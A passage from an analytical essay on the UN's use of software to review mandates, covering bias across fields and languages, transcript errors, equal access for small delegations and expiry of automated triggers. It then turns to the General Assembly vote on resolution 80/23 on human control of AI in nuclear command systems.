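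Pakistan's delegate pointed out in July that not every paragraph of a resolution creates work for the Secretariat, and asked staff to link each paragraph to the activity and the office responsible. This would make the review more accurate, since two resolutions may overlap in one paragraph and differ in the rest. It would also require many more comparisons. If each text had 20 such paragraphs, there would be 80,000 paragraphs and about 3.2 billion pairs to compare. A machine would be even more useful at that scale, but it would be even harder to check what it had missed.

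### What counts as redundant

Governments disagree about which mandates are redundant, but the calculation assumes that a careful reader could establish this. The least developed countries told the working group that an underfunded mandate should get more funding, not be retired. A program that looked for activity would label an unfunded mandate inactive, so a government's failure to pay for the mandate would become a reason to end it.

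Counting shared mandates would cause a similar problem. About half of the development mandates in the budget are cited by more than one entity, compared with about a third of those on peace and security. A program that treated shared citations as a sign of duplication would therefore flag development mandates more often. Under resolution 80/251, the review may not disadvantage development, human rights or peace and security. Staff could check for such a disadvantage by comparing the share of wrong flags in each field.

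Repetition can also have a purpose. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) examines cuts in how often independent human rights experts report to the Assembly, following a 2025 resolution that aimed to make the workload manageable. A classifier may label two reports on one country's prisons as duplicates, while a prisoner's family may see the second as another chance to embarrass the government. Members may still decide that one report is enough, but they should know what they would lose by dropping the second.

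### Languages and small delegations

The UN could test whether its software works equally well in each language with little extra work, because its resolutions already exist in six official languages. Staff could run the classifier on every version of the same texts. If it flagged 560 texts in English and 700 in Arabic, the difference would have to come from the software or the translations, since the mandates are the same.

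Small errors in one language can also change a negotiation. In the July transcript, the Russian delegate says the Secretariat could combine "less than 55%" of reports, while every other speaker gives 5%. The delegate, an interpreter or the speech recognition software may have made the mistake. A diplomat who read only that passage would think the Secretariat wanted to merge up to half of its reports. At the same meeting, Iran's delegate asked for human oversight of the transcripts, and Suzuki answered that they were not part of the official record.

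Timor-Leste's delegate said that a full mandate registry would be "transformative" for small delegations, which struggle to follow so many reports and meetings. South Korea's delegate asked the Secretariat to give all delegates access to its data portals, and training if necessary. Access should include the files as well as a chat window. The UN's transcripts can already be downloaded in formats that other software can read, so a mission that distrusts the Secretariat's summary can use a different model to produce its own.

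The Secretariat could check whether access is equal in practice by asking diplomats from large and small missions to find, for example, every active mandate on fisheries and the office responsible for each. If diplomats from small missions took three times as long, their access would be unequal even though they could log in to the same system.

### Expiry dates and working without the machine

A trigger for an automatic payment goes out of date when conditions change. Suppose a fund pays whenever a river passes a level it used to reach once every two years. If heavier rains bring the river to that level every year, the fund will pay twice as often, and may run out of money before a worse flood elsewhere. Giving the trigger an expiry date forces somebody to review it.

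In resolution 80/251, members agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, and encouraged reviews every three to five years. The same interval would suit many triggers. But the United Nations warns of "inertia" in reviews, a tendency to renew mandates by default. Renewal should therefore require a record of the trigger's payments, false alarms and misses. Expiry can also do harm if members are late to renew a rule and a flood arrives after it lapses. Allowing a named official to grant one short extension would cover that gap without making the rule permanent.

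Working without the machine is fairly easy for most UN bodies today. Only 14 per cent of UN organisations report high or very high digital maturity, according to the United Nations. It will become harder as experienced staff leave and their successors learn mainly to correct the machine's drafts. One remedy is to have staff do a tenth of the work unaided. If the machine halves the time a document takes, 100 documents that would each take an hour by hand take 50 hours with it. Doing ten by hand raises the total to 55 hours, an increase of 10 per cent, and gives managers a regular comparison between human and machine work.

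### The vote on nuclear command systems

Governments accepted human oversight of the Secretariat's software with little opposition, but they disagreed about oversight of their own systems. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution demands human control and oversight of those systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

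The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted no. They are six of the nine states known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no.

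At least three of the opponents accept the basic principle. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom say they will keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Assembly took note of both statements in the resolution that France, the United Kingdom and the United States then opposed.

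The resolution's scope may explain part of the opposition. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision, whereas the resolution covers whole systems, which could include the warnings and recommendations that reach a leader beforehand. But the French and British wording also covers informing decisions, so scope alone does not explain their votes. Nuclear-armed states may also have disliked a demand from the Assembly about their arsenals, or the preamble's claim that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war.

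Human control matters more in nuclear command than in the mandate review, and it is harder to check. A government that doubts a flagged mandate can read the text, vote to keep it, and propose it again next year if the others end it. A leader who receives a machine's warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide, and nobody can reverse a launch. No state will let rivals plant false alarms in its command system to see whether its officers catch them. The resolution instead asks nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry them out. Other governments would learn from a published policy who is supposed to decide, but not how long that person would have or what they could consult besides the machine.
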